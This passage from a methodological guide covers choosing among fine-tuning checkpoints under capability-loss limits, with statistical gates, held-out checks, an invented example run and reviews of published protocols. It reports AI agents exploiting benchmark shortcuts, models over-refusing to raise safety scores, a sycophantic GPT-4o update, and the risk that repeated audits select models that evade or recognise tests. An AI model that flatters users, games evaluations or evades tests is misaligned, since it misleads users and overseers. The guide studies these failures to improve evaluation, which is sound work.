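Ten tests at 5% each can keep the overall error rate at 5% because testing stops at the first failure. Consider the first checkpoint in the order whose true loss exceeds the limit. A false pass can happen only if this checkpoint passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) proves this and adds that any order is valid, though some orders yield more good candidates than others. The previous section's advice to test weak blends before strong ones uses the same principle.

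In the invented run, testing the checkpoints in a poor order makes the developer miss a safer one. Suppose the limit is a loss of 4 points per benchmark and each benchmark has 4,000 questions, so an observed loss must be below 3.18 points to pass. If the developer tests in order of training steps, A and B pass, and C fails because it loses 9 points on instructions. Testing stops there, before D, which would have passed because its worst loss is 3 points. The developer keeps B, whose mean safety is 6 points lower than D's.

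One solution is to start from several places in the order and divide the error rate among them. With starts at A and D, each sequence gets 2.5% and the cutoff becomes 3.02 points. The sequence from A again stops at C. In the sequence from D, D narrowly passes and testing stops at E, so the developer can now choose from A, B and D. The starting points must also be fixed in advance, and each additional one makes every test stricter.

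### Learn then Test and Pareto Testing

*Learn then Test* generalizes this approach to choosing the settings of a predictive system. To apply it to checkpoints, the developer assumes that each checkpoint's true capability loss exceeds the limit, then calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed result would be under that assumption. The developer then decides which checkpoints to accept using fixed-sequence testing, Bonferroni or another procedure that controls the family-wise error rate. The set of accepted checkpoints may be empty.

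With probability at least 1 − δ, every checkpoint in the set is within the limit. A developer can therefore pick the safest checkpoint in the set without weakening the guarantee. If each checkpoint had only passed a separate 5% test, that choice could favour one that had passed by luck. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) uses the method for robots that predict what people will do, and obtains a set of settings with the same kind of guarantee that all of them meet a chosen risk level.

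The loss doesn't have to rise steadily during training. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes dropping this requirement as the advance over an earlier method. This suits checkpoints, since C had fewer training steps than D but lost three times as much on its worst benchmark.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the p-values, and the normal approximation behind the non-inferiority gate is accurate only with enough questions. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) gives a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any sample size as long as the questions are independent draws from the same source. However, this test needs many more questions. To pass a checkpoint with an observed loss of zero and a 3-point limit, the normal approximation needs about 300 questions if 10% of answers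 change, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs about 6,700. Bounds that account for how few answers change need far fewer questions than Hoeffding's inequality, and the normal approximation seems adequate for tests with several hundred questions.

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) introduces Pareto Testing, which uses data to find a good order for testing candidates. The developer divides the questions into two groups and uses the first to find the frontier and rank its candidates from most to least likely to pass. They then test the candidates in that order on the second group, stopping at the first failure. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which applies the method to locating sounds, adds a last step that keeps only the accepted settings on the frontier for the remaining goals. If safety is the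 only remaining goal, this step selects the safest accepted checkpoint.

This solves the problem with C. D is safer than C and has a smaller worst loss, so C is no longer on the frontier, and the order after the baseline becomes A, B, D, E. With the 4-point limit, A, B and D all pass at the full 5% level and E fails. The developer keeps D without having to guess a second starting point.

The questions used to order the checkpoints can't also be used to test them, so the method may need more questions than a benchmark has. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, far fewer than the 4,000 in the example, even before it is split. If few questions are used for ordering, a bad order may cause the method to miss a good checkpoint, but it can't increase the chance of a false pass.

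Both methods control only the risks that the developer tests, here capability loss on questions like those in the benchmarks. D's safety score is the highest among the accepted checkpoints, so the developer still has to measure its safety gain on fresh questions.

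## Checking that the gain is more than a fit to the chosen benchmarks

A confirmation set removes luck from the reported gain, but its questions usually come from the same benchmarks as the selection set. If a checkpoint has learned something that works only on those benchmarks, it will still score well on new questions from them, but that score won't reliably predict how it behaves elsewhere.

Suppose the jailbreak benchmark in the invented run wraps every harmful request in a role-play story, and checkpoint C has mostly learned to refuse role-play stories. C would still resist about 84% of attacks on new role-play questions, but it might resist only 42% of attacks that reword the request instead, about as many as the baseline. Its mean safety would then fall from 78 to 64, below A's. Testing on more role-play questions would let the developer estimate the 84% more precisely, but it would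 not expose C's weakness to reworded requests.

A model can score higher by adapting to the form of one benchmark, by refusing or hedging more, or by changing in a way that weakens an ability nobody tested. Each possibility needs a separate check.

### Searches scored on one benchmark

The agents in the Anthropic study normally had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, then retrained with its winning method and tested the resulting model on the other benchmarks. The method closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark the agents had worked on. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that training had made the model worse. This gap is too large to be explained by luck in picking the winning method.

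The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. But when the researchers ran each team's best method on three tests that the team had not worked on, the mean change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

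That mean is a little hard to interpret because it combines two unseen jailbreak tests with the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. A model that simply refused more could do better on the jailbreak tests and worse on the harmless prompts, and the changes might cancel. But here one score rose and two fell, so the model must have got worse on at least one of the unseen jailbreak tests.

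Choosing among five checkpoints involves far less searching than trying hundreds of methods, so it can't produce this much overfitting by itself, but the training data can. If the safety examples resemble one benchmark's prompts, later checkpoints will probably fit that benchmark more closely, and ranking checkpoints by that benchmark will favour the later ones.

### Gains that carried over

The searches with several benchmarks did much better. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, which is very unlikely to be luck. The gains also carried over to larger models. In the Petri audits, the reported methods were safer than the baseline for almost every failure and conversation length.

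The held-out benchmarks were not equally demanding, as a grouping by what changed shows:

| What differed from the agents' benchmarks | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios only | Power seeking, privacy | New games from a set of text adventures that the agents' benchmarks also used |
| Dataset or subject | Sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty | Science questions, for concealing uncertainty |
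| Subject and format | Prompt injection, social bias | Instructions hidden in the output of software tools |

The evidence is weakest for the two failures in the first row, because a trick that works on some of the games could easily work on the rest.

A gain that carries over to a different dataset may still come from a shortcut that works on both. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. On maths, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On coding, they worked out how to group solutions by the model that had written them, and which groups were more often right. Neither shortcut had anything to do with the research question. Yet high-scoring methods that relied on such patterns also did well on test problems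 that were harder or came from a different source, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They tested two ideas on maths and coding that had worked on chat data, and one failed on coding. When they tried another idea in Anthropic's production training, it added half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their setup was to blame, because they had tried only one simple way to read out the model's preferences, but the small-scale result still predicted the large-scale one poorly.

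Beating the baseline on a held-out benchmark also doesn't show that most of the gain carried over, because a method that kept only a tenth of its gain on new material would still beat the baseline if the test were large enough. A developer should therefore compare the share of headroom closed on the held-out benchmark with the share closed on the selection benchmarks. If a checkpoint closes 45% on the selection benchmarks and 40% on the held-out one, most of the gain has carried over. If it closes only 5% on the held-out one, most of the gain is specific to the selection benchmarks.

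### Whether a higher score means safer behaviour

The held-out results concern the leading methods. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard, with 100 three-turn conversations each. Lower ratings are safer:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
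| Middle | 5.42 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.65 | 2.1 |

The ranking predicts behaviour in the audits to some extent, since methods in the middle did far better than those at the bottom. Above the middle, it seems to predict little. On prompt injection, the median method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. On deception, the winner did no better than the median method.

The gains may flatten because methods near the top gained their last points by fitting the benchmarks. For prompt injection, another possible explanation is that a rating of 2.5 is already close to the best possible rating of 1. That can't explain the flattening for deception, where the ratings had plenty of room to improve. Chen and colleagues treat the flattening as an open question, because four methods on two failures can't distinguish gains that stop from gains that continue too slowly to detect.

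A side experiment also suggests that benchmarks can be a poor way to choose between top-ranked methods. The researchers repeated two searches but let the agents train only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, the new winner beat the original on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was only slightly safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the new winner matched the original on the benchmarks but was far safer in the audits.

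If this holds more widely, the developer gives up little real safety by taking a checkpoint a few points below the top score. It would then make sense to choose the high-scoring checkpoint with the smallest capability loss. The evidence is thin, but auditing three or four checkpoints from different parts of the ranking would show whether it holds for a given run.

### Refusals and broken answers

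Refusing more is the easiest way to raise many safety scores, as happened with the methods that failed the over-refusal gate in the single-benchmark jailbreak searches. An audit may not catch this. In the study's jailbreak audits, the auditor disguised a clearly harmful request and a clear refusal earned the best rating, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Only harmless requests can reveal over-refusal, which is why the week-long runs on ten failures had a separate gate for it.

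A model can also get a misleading score because its answers no longer make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned small models on ARC and BoolQ, two question sets where the correct response is a single letter or word. Some of the models then answered safety prompts the same way, and one replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder.

Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, scored the answers. It marked many meaningless replies as unsafe, although they helped nobody. One Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave harmful answers 27.0% of the time before training and apparently 48.7% after training on ARC, but at least part of that rise must come from Llama Guard's errors.

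Whether a broken model looks safer or less safe depends on the judge. In the Anthropic study's runs on larger models, the judge rated gibberish as harmless, so a broken model would have looked safer. A judge that checks only whether the model complied would probably make the same mistake, because a stray letter doesn't fulfill a harmful request. A developer who uses several judges could therefore get a safety gain from one and a safety loss from another for the same damaged checkpoint.

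Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside their safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a high value often means that the text is incoherent. They calculated it with GPT-2, an old, small model that takes little computation to run. This check wouldn't catch every problem. For example, a stock refusal repeated in response to every question could have low perplexity because it is fluent and predictable.

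Judges can disagree about coherent answers too. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful often fell during training while the share that a second judge classified as compliant rose. After maths training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts but less safe on another. A checkpoint's safety gain should therefore appear with more than one judge and more than one set of prompts before the developer relies on it.

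### Comparing methods at the same capability

A safety method can also look good because it has undone some of the training it was supposed to make safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that comparisons should start from a capability goal, because arbitrary training settings can otherwise decide which method looks safer. They compared ordinary fine-tuning by LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with SafeLoRA, which adjusts those weights afterwards to preserve the original model's safety training. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths:

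| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The SafeLoRA checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers had lost most of the improvement in maths. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint allows a much fairer comparison because it nearly matches LoRA's accuracy, and it gave harmful answers less than half as often as LoRA.

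Testing only on maths would have misled a developer about science, where SafeLoRA's advantage didn't hold. When the same model was trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was 4.1 points less accurate than LoRA's and gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for LoRA's. With about 1,800 safety prompts, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference in harmful answers.

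To compare two methods at matched capability, the developer sets a minimum capability score and takes each method's safest checkpoint that meets it. If the two checkpoints still differ in capability, the developer can roughly correct for this by interpolating between neighbouring checkpoints. In the invented run, checkpoints C and D have mean capabilities of 68.33 and 67.67, so interpolation gives a mean safety of about 78.5 at a capability of 68. A second method should beat that safety score at the same capability, regardless of how safe its safest checkpoint is at a capability of 63.

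Matching methods on their capability score controls only for the abilities that the score measures. Two methods can have equal maths scores even though one of them has made the model worse at coding or French.

### When the behaviour isn't among the tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update had passed the company's review.

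The automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which OpenAI compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new model with those of other users. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI released it because the measured results were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

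A larger sample or a fresh set of questions wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI wasn't measuring the behaviour that failed. The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test tracked thumbs-up ratings too. The company says such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test based on the same ratings.

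OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. That seems right for serious concerns, but this case can't show how reliable testers' impressions are in general. OpenAI doesn't report how often experts felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. A more practical rule would be to treat a tester's unease as a reason to write a new test before release.

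Lost abilities can escape notice in the same way. The Anthropic study measured capability in three areas and covered each incompletely. Its version of the instruction-following test left out five of the benchmark's 25 types of instruction, including requests to answer in a particular language. Its knowledge test checked only which of four letters the model gave the highest probability, so a model could keep its score while losing the ability to write a clear explanation. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the safety gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters if the developer plans to keep training the chosen checkpoint.

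### Whether repeated use wears tests out

A developer who finds a problem, changes the training and tests again is partly searching for a model that passes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about catching serious misalignment through repeated audits and retraining, acknowledges that after many rounds, the first model to pass may be one that evades the tests. Its author thinks that a developer with excellent versions of many different tests could plausibly run thousands of rounds without much damage, while one with only two or three tests could run into trouble after a handful of rounds. The author more or less admits that these are guesses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly suggests that selection pressure may be a finite resource, which developers can use up by selecting too hard on a fixed set of metrics.

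The argument against worrying too much is that a test becomes less informative only if its results influence what the developer tries next. Suppose that one training run in five produces a truly safer model, and that a test passes 80% of those models and 20% of the others. Half the models that pass are then safer. If the developer discards each failure and starts again with an unrelated method, the next model to pass still has a 50% chance of being safer, however many have failed before it. If the developer instead trains on the test itself, models that are no safer may also learn to pass 80% of the time. The chance that a passing model is safer would then fall to 20%, the same as before the test.

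Real attempts are usually related, which weakens the argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's methods are decent, so that 40% of runs produce a safer model, and a 50% chance that they are useless, so that none do. On average, one run in five still produces a safer model, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being safer. But if four attempts fail and the fifth passes, the chance is only 25%, because the failures suggest that the methods are useless. The test is as accurate as before, but safer models are probably rarer than the developer had hoped.

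Training on a test is not always a mistake. If it made the test useless but raised the share of truly safer models from 20% to 70%, the developer would be better off than with a pass on the untouched test. But the developer would need another test to know that the share had risen.

Choosing among the checkpoints of a single run causes little overfitting to the benchmarks, because one checkpoint's score has no effect on how another turns out. Retraining after each failure causes much more, and an automated search can cause the most. Wen and colleagues let their agents request scores without limit, and say that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Limiting the requests suppressed the agents' tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten requests across hundreds of hours of work.

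The essay's remedy is to add new tests late in the process. These help most if they can fail for different reasons from the old ones. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that separate pieces of safety evidence often share assumptions and methods, so their agreement can make people overconfident. In the Anthropic study, for example, one Claude model was both auditor and judge in the Petri audits, which targeted the same behaviours as the benchmarks. The audits are a good check on whether a method only fits the benchmarks' format, but a weaker one on whether the benchmarks define the problem correctly.

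A new test is also less useful if the model can recognise it as a test. In a separate post, Redwood Research argues that alignment assessments of frontier models are less reliable than developers suggest. It considers tests for hidden capabilities weak partly because the models probably recognise them.

### What to check before trusting a gain

The developer needs at least one held-out test with a different format as well as different questions to find out whether a checkpoint has adapted to a benchmark's form. In the invented run, this check matters most for C because most of its safety gain comes from its jailbreak score. A few hundred attacks of a kind that appears in neither the training data nor the selection benchmark would show whether the 44-point gain is real. Simulated conversations on the same topic can then test behaviour that no fixed set of questions covers.

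To check for unnecessary refusals, the developer should run both ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 prompts of the latter kind. To check for hedging, the developer should use questions that the baseline answers correctly, so that "I'm not sure" counts as a loss. It also helps to read a random sample of the answers. If 5% of all answers are broken, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

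Lost abilities are the hardest to check because no set of tests can cover every possible loss. A developer can reasonably run a broad set of benchmarks once, on only the chosen checkpoint and the baseline, including tasks unlike those in the capability gate, such as coding, other languages and long documents. With 20 benchmarks and a 5% significance level, one will look worse by chance on average even if nothing has changed, so a single drop should lead to a larger test of that ability rather than to rejecting the checkpoint immediately. People who know the product should also use the model for a while and write down anything that seems odd for the developer to test.

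The developer should leave at least one of these tests unused until the choice is final. If the checkpoint fails that test and the developer retrains to fix the problem, the test has influenced the next version, which then needs a new one.

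## Writing the rule down and reporting the result

A developer should write the whole selection rule before scoring any checkpoint, in enough detail that someone else could apply it to the same scores and choose the same checkpoint. The rule below is for the invented run, and the reasons for its steps are in the earlier sections.

### The rule

1. Candidates: the baseline and the checkpoints from steps 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 of one training run, with no blends.
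2. Questions: 8,000 for each capability benchmark and 800 for each safety benchmark. A random half forms the selection set and the rest the confirmation set. Nobody scores a checkpoint on the confirmation set before step 7.
3. Capability gate: a checkpoint passes if its observed loss plus 1.645 paired standard errors is below 3 points on each of knowledge, maths and instructions. A test that crashed or never ran counts as a failure.
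4. Safety score: the geometric mean of headroom closed on jailbreaks, honesty and sycophancy, or zero if any of the three failed to improve.
5. Choice: the highest safety score wins. Scores within 0.05 of the highest count as tied. The smallest loss on the worst capability benchmark breaks a tie, then the earliest step.
6. Fallback: if no checkpoint passes step 3, keep the baseline and report that none passed.
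7. Confirmation: record the choice, then score that checkpoint, the baseline and the final checkpoint on the confirmation set. The chosen checkpoint must pass the capability gate again, and its mean safety gain minus 1.645 standard errors must exceed 5 points.
8. Failed confirmation: keep the baseline. Another attempt needs new confirmation questions.

The last sentence of step 3 follows *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a small model that trains on tasks it proposes for itself. The paper's release gate treats any unmeasured check as failed. Without that sentence, a checkpoint whose maths test crashed could not be rejected on maths.

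The tie margin in step 5 also sets a minimum safety gain. The baseline scores zero on safety and has no capability loss, so it will nearly always win a tie against a checkpoint that scores 0.05 or less.

A real rule should also limit over-refusal in step 3, but the invented run has no scores for it. A developer who can't find 8,000 questions per benchmark would have to write more or accept a looser limit.

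The rule has much the same outline as the release procedure in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026). They fix the limits first, search on one set of data, freeze a candidate, test it against the current model on fresh examples and keep the current model if the test fails. In one of their simulations, one of a model's 32 skills had fallen slightly too far. A gate that blocked only statistically significant harm released the model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority gate. The first gate's release rate was so high partly because it divided its error rate among 32 tests, which made harm even harder to detect.

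### The example run from start to finish

With 4,000 selection questions per capability benchmark and 10% of answers changing, step 3 gives these results:

| Checkpoint | Worst capability loss | Loss plus 1.645 SE | Gate | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.82 | pass | 0.171 |
| B | 2 | 2.82 | pass | 0.302 |
| C | 9 | 9.8 | fail | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3.82 | fail | 0.449 |
| E (final) | 9 | 9.8 | fail | 0.630 |

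B beats A by 0.131, well outside the tie margin, so the developer records B as the choice and opens the confirmation set.

The confirmation figures are invented too. B's mean safety gain is 11.4 points on the fresh questions, compared with 13.0 on the selection set. Its capability losses are 0.2 points in knowledge, 1.2 in maths and 2.1 in instructions. The upper bound on the instructions loss is 2.92 points, so B passes the gate by 0.08 points.

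If 30%, 20% and 15% of answers changed on the three safety benchmarks, the mean gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The lower bound on the gain is then 9.3, so B passes this test easily. The fall from 13.0 to 11.4 could easily be noise, because the difference between two independent measurements of the same gain would have a standard error of 1.8 points.

### If the chosen checkpoint fails confirmation

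B could easily have failed the confirmation test. If its true loss in instructions is 2 points, it passes a test of this size only about 64% of the time. If B had failed, the developer would have been tempted to try A on the same questions.

Using the confirmation set a second time could raise the chance of a false pass to nearly 10%. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 models that were all just over the limit, reusing the test without correction led to the release of one of them in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

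The developer could allow for a second attempt by testing each checkpoint at the 2.5% significance level. But this would lower the cutoff from 2.18 points to 2.02, so B's 2.1-point loss would fail.

A fixed order works better here. The developer tests A first at the full 5% level and tests B only if A passes. The developer chooses B if both pass and A if only A passes. If A's true loss is 1 point, it would pass about 99% of the time, so the developer would almost certainly end up with some safety gain. This procedure requires 12,000 more capability answers and has to be in the written rule from the start. The developer can't use the fresh safety scores to choose between A and B.

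### What to report

This table shows a report on the invented run. The intervals are 90% intervals, which match the gate's 5% error rate in one direction.

| Entry | Example run | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates and seeds | 5 checkpoints and the baseline, 1 seed | How far luck could have inflated the winner's score, and whether anyone has repeated the training |
| Mean safety gain over the baseline | 13.0 on the selection set, 11.4 on fresh questions (9.3 to 13.5) | How much of the gain holds on new questions |
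| Gain on each safety benchmark, fresh questions | Jailbreaks 20.0, honesty 10.3, sycophancy 4.0 | Whether one benchmark supplies most of the gain |
| Mean safety relative to the final checkpoint, fresh questions | 15.7 points lower | What the developer gave up by not keeping E |
| Capability losses, fresh questions | Knowledge 0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0), maths 1.2 (0.4 to 2.0), instructions 2.1 (1.3 to 2.9) | Whether each loss is within the limit, and how narrowly |
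| Final checkpoint's capability losses, fresh questions | 4.1, 7.8 and 9.2 | Whether the developer had good reason to reject E |
| Choice under nearby limits | A at 2 points, B at 3, D at 4 | How much depends on the exact limit |
| Choice under other safety weights | B at any weights | Whether the developer could have picked the winner by adjusting the weights |
| Rejected candidates | C, D and E, with all their scores | Whether the gate removed a safer model, and by how much |
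| Departures from the rule | None | Whether the developer followed the plan |

The row on nearby limits is probably the most useful, because it shows that B is the choice only for limits between about 2.8 and 3.8 points. A reader who would have accepted a 4-point loss can see that D was available and much safer. By contrast, the safety weights can't affect the choice between A and B, because B is better on all three benchmarks.

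Whether a checkpoint passes also depends on the type of interval. A 95% interval for B's loss in instructions runs from 1.1 to 3.1 points, so B would have failed under the stricter standard that the EMA recommends for clinical trials. The developer should state the gate's error rate next to the result.

The comparison with the final checkpoint needs its own row. Chang and colleagues similarly advise reporting the benefit of more validation data, the gain over another selection rule and the gain over the final checkpoint as three separate quantities.

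### Which rule keeps which checkpoint

The earlier sections applied many rules to the same invented scores. These are some of their choices:

| Rule | Model kept |
|---|---|
| Keep the last checkpoint | E |
| Safety first, with capability only to break exact ties | E |
| Safety gain minus capability loss, weight 1 | E |
| Highest harmonic mean of safety and capability | E |
| Observed loss of at most 3 points per benchmark, then mean safety | D |
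| Mean loss of at most 2.5 points and 4 on any benchmark, then mean safety | D |
| Mean loss of at most 2 points, then mean safety | C |
| Safety gain minus capability loss, weight 3 | C |
| Mean loss of at most 2 points, then geometric mean of headroom closed | B |
| No significant loss on 400 questions per benchmark, then mean safety | B |
| Non-inferiority at 3 points, 4,000 questions | B |
| Non-inferiority at 3 points, 2,000 questions | A |
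| Safety gain minus capability loss, weight 15 | A |
| Non-inferiority at 3 points, 400 questions | Baseline |
| Capability first, with safety only to break exact ties | Baseline |

Each of the six models wins under at least one rule. Some of these rules are better than others, but a developer who had seen the scores could make most of them sound reasonable.

The limit "no benchmark may fall by more than 3 points" can lead to checkpoint D, B or A, or to the baseline, depending on the gate and the number of questions. A report that gives the limit without the gate therefore states only part of the rule.

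### How published protocols compare

Park and colleagues chose their PragReST checkpoints on one set of questions and reported results on others. They fixed their selection rule in advance and describe it unusually clearly. Exact ties go to the later checkpoint, which they reason has absorbed more of the training. This is a sensible default when training is meant to add a skill, but a poor one when further training may reduce capability.

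The rule has no capability limit, so it would have kept the most accurate checkpoint regardless of what else that checkpoint had lost. But Park and colleagues also compared the chosen models with the originals on general benchmarks, and the scores were close. The largest drop was 0.9 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model on a 10% sample of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. They give no interval for this drop. With about 1,200 questions in the sample, the upper bound would be 2.4 points if 10% of answers changed, which would pass, and 3.0 points if 20% changed, which would be borderline.

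They also scored checkpoints with the same judge that supplied the training reward, so a checkpoint that had learned to fool the judge would still rank highly. Their training settings imply up to about 94 checkpoints per run, but their description of the rule doesn't give the number, and their results don't include the last checkpoint for comparison.

A recent open model report is closer to the problem considered here. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *Agaram 2.5B*, describe a Tamil and English chat model that they built as a team of three. Before the pilot runs, they wrote a rule that compared each checkpoint with the model they had already shown to the public. A checkpoint was eligible if:

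- its translation score was no more than 1.0 point lower in either direction
- it made no mistakes on short tests about its identity and about users in crisis
- its score for using tools was no lower

The earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score would win.

No checkpoint was eligible under the team's rule. From step 700 onward, the checkpoints failed only one item, in which a user falsely claims that the model earlier said it was Gemma, Google's model. The team waived that item and chose step 700. Without the waiver they would have had no model to release, and their rule didn't say what to do if no checkpoint was eligible.

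They then tested step 700 on 100 prompts that no model had been given before. An AI judge compared its replies with those of two earlier models. The plan required a net preference for step 700 of at least 10 points over each earlier model, with intervals above zero.

| Opponent | Net preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public preview model | +30 | 14.5 to 45.0 |
| Earlier unreleased model | +3 | −12.5 to 18.5 |

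Step 700 therefore failed the joint test, and the team released it anyway. They list this and the waiver among five departures from their plans. They also compared step 700 with the last checkpoint and found no clear preference, a kind of result few reports mention.

The 2-point tie margin is probably the weakest part of the rule. On a different set of 100 prompts, the same judge graded the same replies four times and accepted 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. With that much noise, a second round of grading could easily have changed which checkpoint was selected. The translation and tool checks also used observed scores, with no allowance for error.

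The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* has clearer limits, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 5 points on the tests from earlier releases and 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks. The paper applies these limits to the observed drop, although it reports a 95% interval for the general tasks.

It also checks that the model as served to users gives the same answers as the tested copy on at least 75% of up to eight tasks. This is useful because developers often compress a model before release. When Kumaresan and colleagues compressed theirs to 4 bits per weight, its replies to eight prompts all differed from the original's. One reply said that a pair of slippers is 12 slippers. A selection rule should therefore name the exact file that must pass.

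All of these teams tested the chosen model on material kept out of its training, but they differ in how similar that material is to what they used for selection. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, reserves four whole benchmarks for this test, each covering a broad ability that the developers were trying to improve. This is a stronger check than step 7 of the example rule, which takes its fresh questions from the same benchmarks used for selection.

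### When the written rule is wrong

Following a strict rule can mean giving up a real improvement. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small public dataset of digits, it kept the old model in every run, even after further training had raised average accuracy. They had too few examples to show that nothing had got worse. Before training starts, a developer can calculate the chance that a good checkpoint will pass. If that chance is too low, the developer can add questions or change the limit.

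A rule can also miss something important. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text given to coding agents. Its published scores favour the checkpoint from step 2,200, but the developers released the one from step 2,000 because it was the only one that passed all four tests on real work. It also didn't have a fault they had found in the final checkpoint, which compressed text more at a setting meant to compress it less. The report warns that anyone who repeats the published comparison will choose step 2,200. This disclosure is honest, but readers can't check the private tests behind the choice.

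Some departures from the plan change what the results mean. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) planned to save checkpoints at fixed steps, but saved the intermediate ones when a training measure crossed preset values, so one group of checkpoints came from between steps 84 and 98. The paper lists the change and notes that its averages combine different steps, so a reader can judge whether that matters for a particular result.

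It also helps to report which checkpoint the rule would have chosen. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated its checkpoint choice on 200 random splits of the test prompts. The most common choice matched the reported checkpoint in six of seven settings. For the seventh, the paper discloses that the researchers kept step 25 instead of step 125 because step 25's answers described the hidden behaviour more broadly.

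A developer who wants to depart from the rule should write a dated note before opening the confirmation set. The note should name the checkpoint the rule selected, the one the developer will keep, and the reason for the change. Once that decision is final, the developer can score both checkpoints on the confirmation set and publish both results.

Suppose a tester finds that B gives dangerous medical advice in Spanish, which no benchmark covered. This would justify departing from the rule and keeping A, because the rule could not have accounted for the problem. D's being safer than B would not justify keeping D, because the rule already covered the tradeoff between D's safety and its capability loss. Releasing D would require setting a new limit on capability loss and reporting that the limit is new.

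Departing from the rule after confirmation is harder to defend. If B had failed on the fresh questions, a developer who released it anyway could still publish its measured losses but could no longer claim that it had stayed within the 3-point limit.
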